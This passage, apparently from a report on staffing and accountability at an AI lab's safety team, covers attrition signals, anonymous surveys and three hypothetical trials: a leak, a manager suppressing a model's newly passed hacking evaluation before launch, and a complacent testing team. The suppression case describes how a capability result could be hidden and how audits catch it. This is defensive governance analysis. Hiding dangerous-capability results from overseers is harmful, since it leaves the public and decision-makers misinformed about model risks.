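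Refused offers can reveal a problem before resignations do, because current staff may stay until their shares vest. Zeki found that DeepMind's share of research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. Zeki's founder said that the decline in DeepMind's hiring and retention had coincided with tighter rules on publication. Competitors were also offering large sums in those years, so the rules may have had little effect. The plan's outside interviewer therefore asks candidates who refuse an offer what they chose instead and what they had heard about the team.

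Transfers are easy to overlook because a company's retention figures count people who transfer as having stayed. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had led OpenAI's work on catastrophic risks, moved to an internship on one of its healthcare teams in 2025, as Obsolete reported. He said he wanted to get back to building things. That is a good reason, but the safety team still lost him, so the plan counts transfers separately from resignations and gives each person who transfers an exit interview.

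Managers may notice changes in someone who is about to leave. In *If You've Got Leavin' on Your Mind*, Gardner, Van Iddekinge and Hom (2016) collected examples of such behaviour from managers and from students with work experience, including refusing new projects and acting less like a team player. They found that managers' reports of this behaviour predicted resignations 13 months later, even after controlling for established predictors. In a safety team, however, a researcher may refuse a project because she thinks it is unsafe. The plan lets a manager ask what is wrong when he sees these signs, but forbids him to record them in her appraisal or use them to assign work.

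The plan records how many concerns researchers raise each quarter, how many receive a written answer and how long the answer takes. If the number of concerns falls from nine to two while the average wait grows from four days to thirty, researchers have probably given up on raising them. If the number falls while answers remain quick, managers may have fixed the problems.

### Questions for an anonymous survey

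The plan's survey measures intention to leave with three statements from *Turnover intention of hospital staff in Ontario, Canada*. Each person rates, on a seven-point scale, how much they agree that there is a good chance they will leave within a year or so, that they often think of quitting, and that they will probably look for a new job in the next year. In earlier studies, answers to the three statements agreed well with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha above 0.80. Alpha measures this consistency, and a value near 1 suggests that the statements measure the same thing.

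A lab should choose one version and keep it. *Instruments to measure nurses' intention-to-stay in the profession* describes another scale that researchers have used in versions of 3 to 13 items, with alphas from 0.66 to 0.947. If the lab changes the wording each year, it won't know whether a higher score reflects a change in the staff or in the questions.

Stated intentions predict departures only modestly. In *I'm too old for this!*, a study of employees at several companies, people who intended to leave had about 1.3 times the odds of being gone two years later. If annual attrition among the others is 20 per cent, 36 per cent of them would leave over two years, compared with 42 per cent of those who intended to leave. A manager therefore can't learn from the survey who will resign, and he shouldn't try to find out.

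Safety climate, the staff's shared sense of how seriously their workplace takes safety, is harder to ask about. The Ontario survey also used scales for supervisors' leadership, teamwork and mindful organising (how alert a group is to small problems and how openly its members discuss them). These scales measure something close to safety climate, but they come from hospitals, so the lab should first try the questions on a few researchers. It should also add questions about whether researchers would report an unwelcome result and expect an answer.

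In a team of forty, a manager could identify someone from her age and job title. The outside interviewer therefore runs the survey, asks for no personal details and reports no score for a group of fewer than ten. If 28 people answer one year and 18 the next, the drop in responses matters more than a small change in the average score, because frightened people may not trust a promise of anonymity enough to answer.

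### Trial one: a leak

A news site publishes the architecture of the lab's unreleased model. The access log shows that 14 members of the team had opened the design document. One of them talks to outside evaluators every week, and suspicion falls on her.

The log narrows the search, but it is weak evidence against any one person. Suppose the source is one of the 14, and one of them has contacts that make her three times as likely to be the source as each of the others. The chance that she leaked the document is still 3/(3 + 13), or about 19 per cent. The figure is lower if someone outside the 14 could have heard about the design in conversation.

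Under the plan, the security manager can suspend her access to secrets immediately, on full pay. To dismiss her, the lab has to tell her in writing what she disclosed, when, to whom, and which rule this broke. She can then appeal, and the lab makes no public statement about her until the panel has decided. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, says the company told him on his exit call that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", KJZZ reported. OpenAI disputes the researchers' account. Under the plan, the lab would have to show that she had discussed an excluded topic, because the amount of talking would not count as an offence.

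The plan also gives researchers an approved app for messaging evaluators, which keeps each conversation for a year. Only the head of audit can open the archive, and he must tell the panel why. The messages could be evidence for or against a researcher accused of misconduct. Some researchers may write less frankly as a result, but they would know beforehand that their messages are kept and can be opened.

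The plan is better at protecting innocent researchers than at catching leakers. A careful leaker would use a personal phone and leave no record in the archive, so the lab may never find the source, and its executives will be tempted to dismiss someone anyway. Even if the panel finds that a researcher broke no rule, the lab can still dismiss her by saying it no longer trusts her, unless her contract makes the panel's finding binding. The lab should include that term in every contract, though its lawyers will probably resist.

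### Trial two: a suppressed result

Two weeks before a launch, a tester gives a model better tools, and it passes a set of hacking tasks it had previously failed. The head of the team, whose bonus depends on the launch, tells her to leave the result out, saying that real attackers would not have such tools.

The plan works fairly well in this case. The cluster has already recorded the run, so an auditor who compares its list with the release file will find that the run is missing. The two peer reviewers read every run, and either may ask about the omission. The tester can also attach a dissent that her manager cannot edit. The executives might still agree with the manager that the tools are unrealistic, but they would have to do so in writing.

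Gomez and colleagues estimate that even a rapid unscheduled audit takes six to eight weeks, so an auditor who starts when the tester complains will finish a month or more after the launch. The plan therefore routinely includes the comparison of runs in every release file. The comparison takes two days, and the committee cannot meet without it.

A manager who understands the plan can suppress a result with less risk of being caught by preventing the test that would produce it. If he refuses the tester's request for better tools, the second run never happens and the cluster has nothing to record. To make this harder, the release file also has to list every test that a researcher asked for and didn't get, with the reason. The list doesn't help if researchers have learned not to ask for tests.

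The plan is weakest after the committee has read the result. Suppose the committee launches the model anyway and forbids the tester to publish. Nolan recounts a Financial Times report that DeepMind had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo for some sensitive papers on generative AI, which made it harder to publish work that might expose weaknesses in its products. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research. A lab may have good reasons for such a delay, especially if the paper would help an attacker. The plan requires the lab to give the tester its reasons and a date for reconsidering them. In the meantime, she can show the result to an approved evaluator. If the evaluator also needs the lab's permission to publish, the public may never learn the result.

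### Trial three: a team that has stopped criticising itself

Three years later, annual turnover is only four people, survey scores are excellent and researchers raise few concerns. Two popular mentors trained most of the staff, who share a favourite way of testing models and often spend weekends together. Nobody notices that their testing method misses an important ability.

Almost every early sign is now misleading. People stay because they like one another, and they rate their own openness highly because they can't remember a serious disagreement. The checks on access, secrets and experiments still work, since they don't depend on anyone's willingness to criticise a friend. But two researchers from other groups now approve each report too easily, though in good faith, and the auditor doesn't notice because the file is complete.

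Only two of the plan's records might alert the lab to the problem, and neither shows what the method misses. One shows that peer reviews have changed no report's conclusion for a year, and the other shows that the reviewers missed an error that an auditor had planted with the team's agreement.

Rotating the people in charge may help. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has one-year leadership terms, which the company said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives, according to Obsolete. In a team like this one, though, a new chair may be another friend with the same training, so the plan brings in people who learned to test models elsewhere. Four times a year, a team from outside the lab repeats an important test without first seeing the original method. If each repeat takes three people one 40-hour week, the work averages about nine hours a week over the year, less than half the time the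 weekly activity reports used to take.

An outside team could well find the missing ability, unless its members share the assumption that hid it. They may share it, because the field is small and the two mentors probably taught some of them too. The lab could invite an engineer from aviation or nuclear power to ask why the testers trust their method. She wouldn't know enough about AI models to design a better test, but she might ask a question that nobody on the team could answer.
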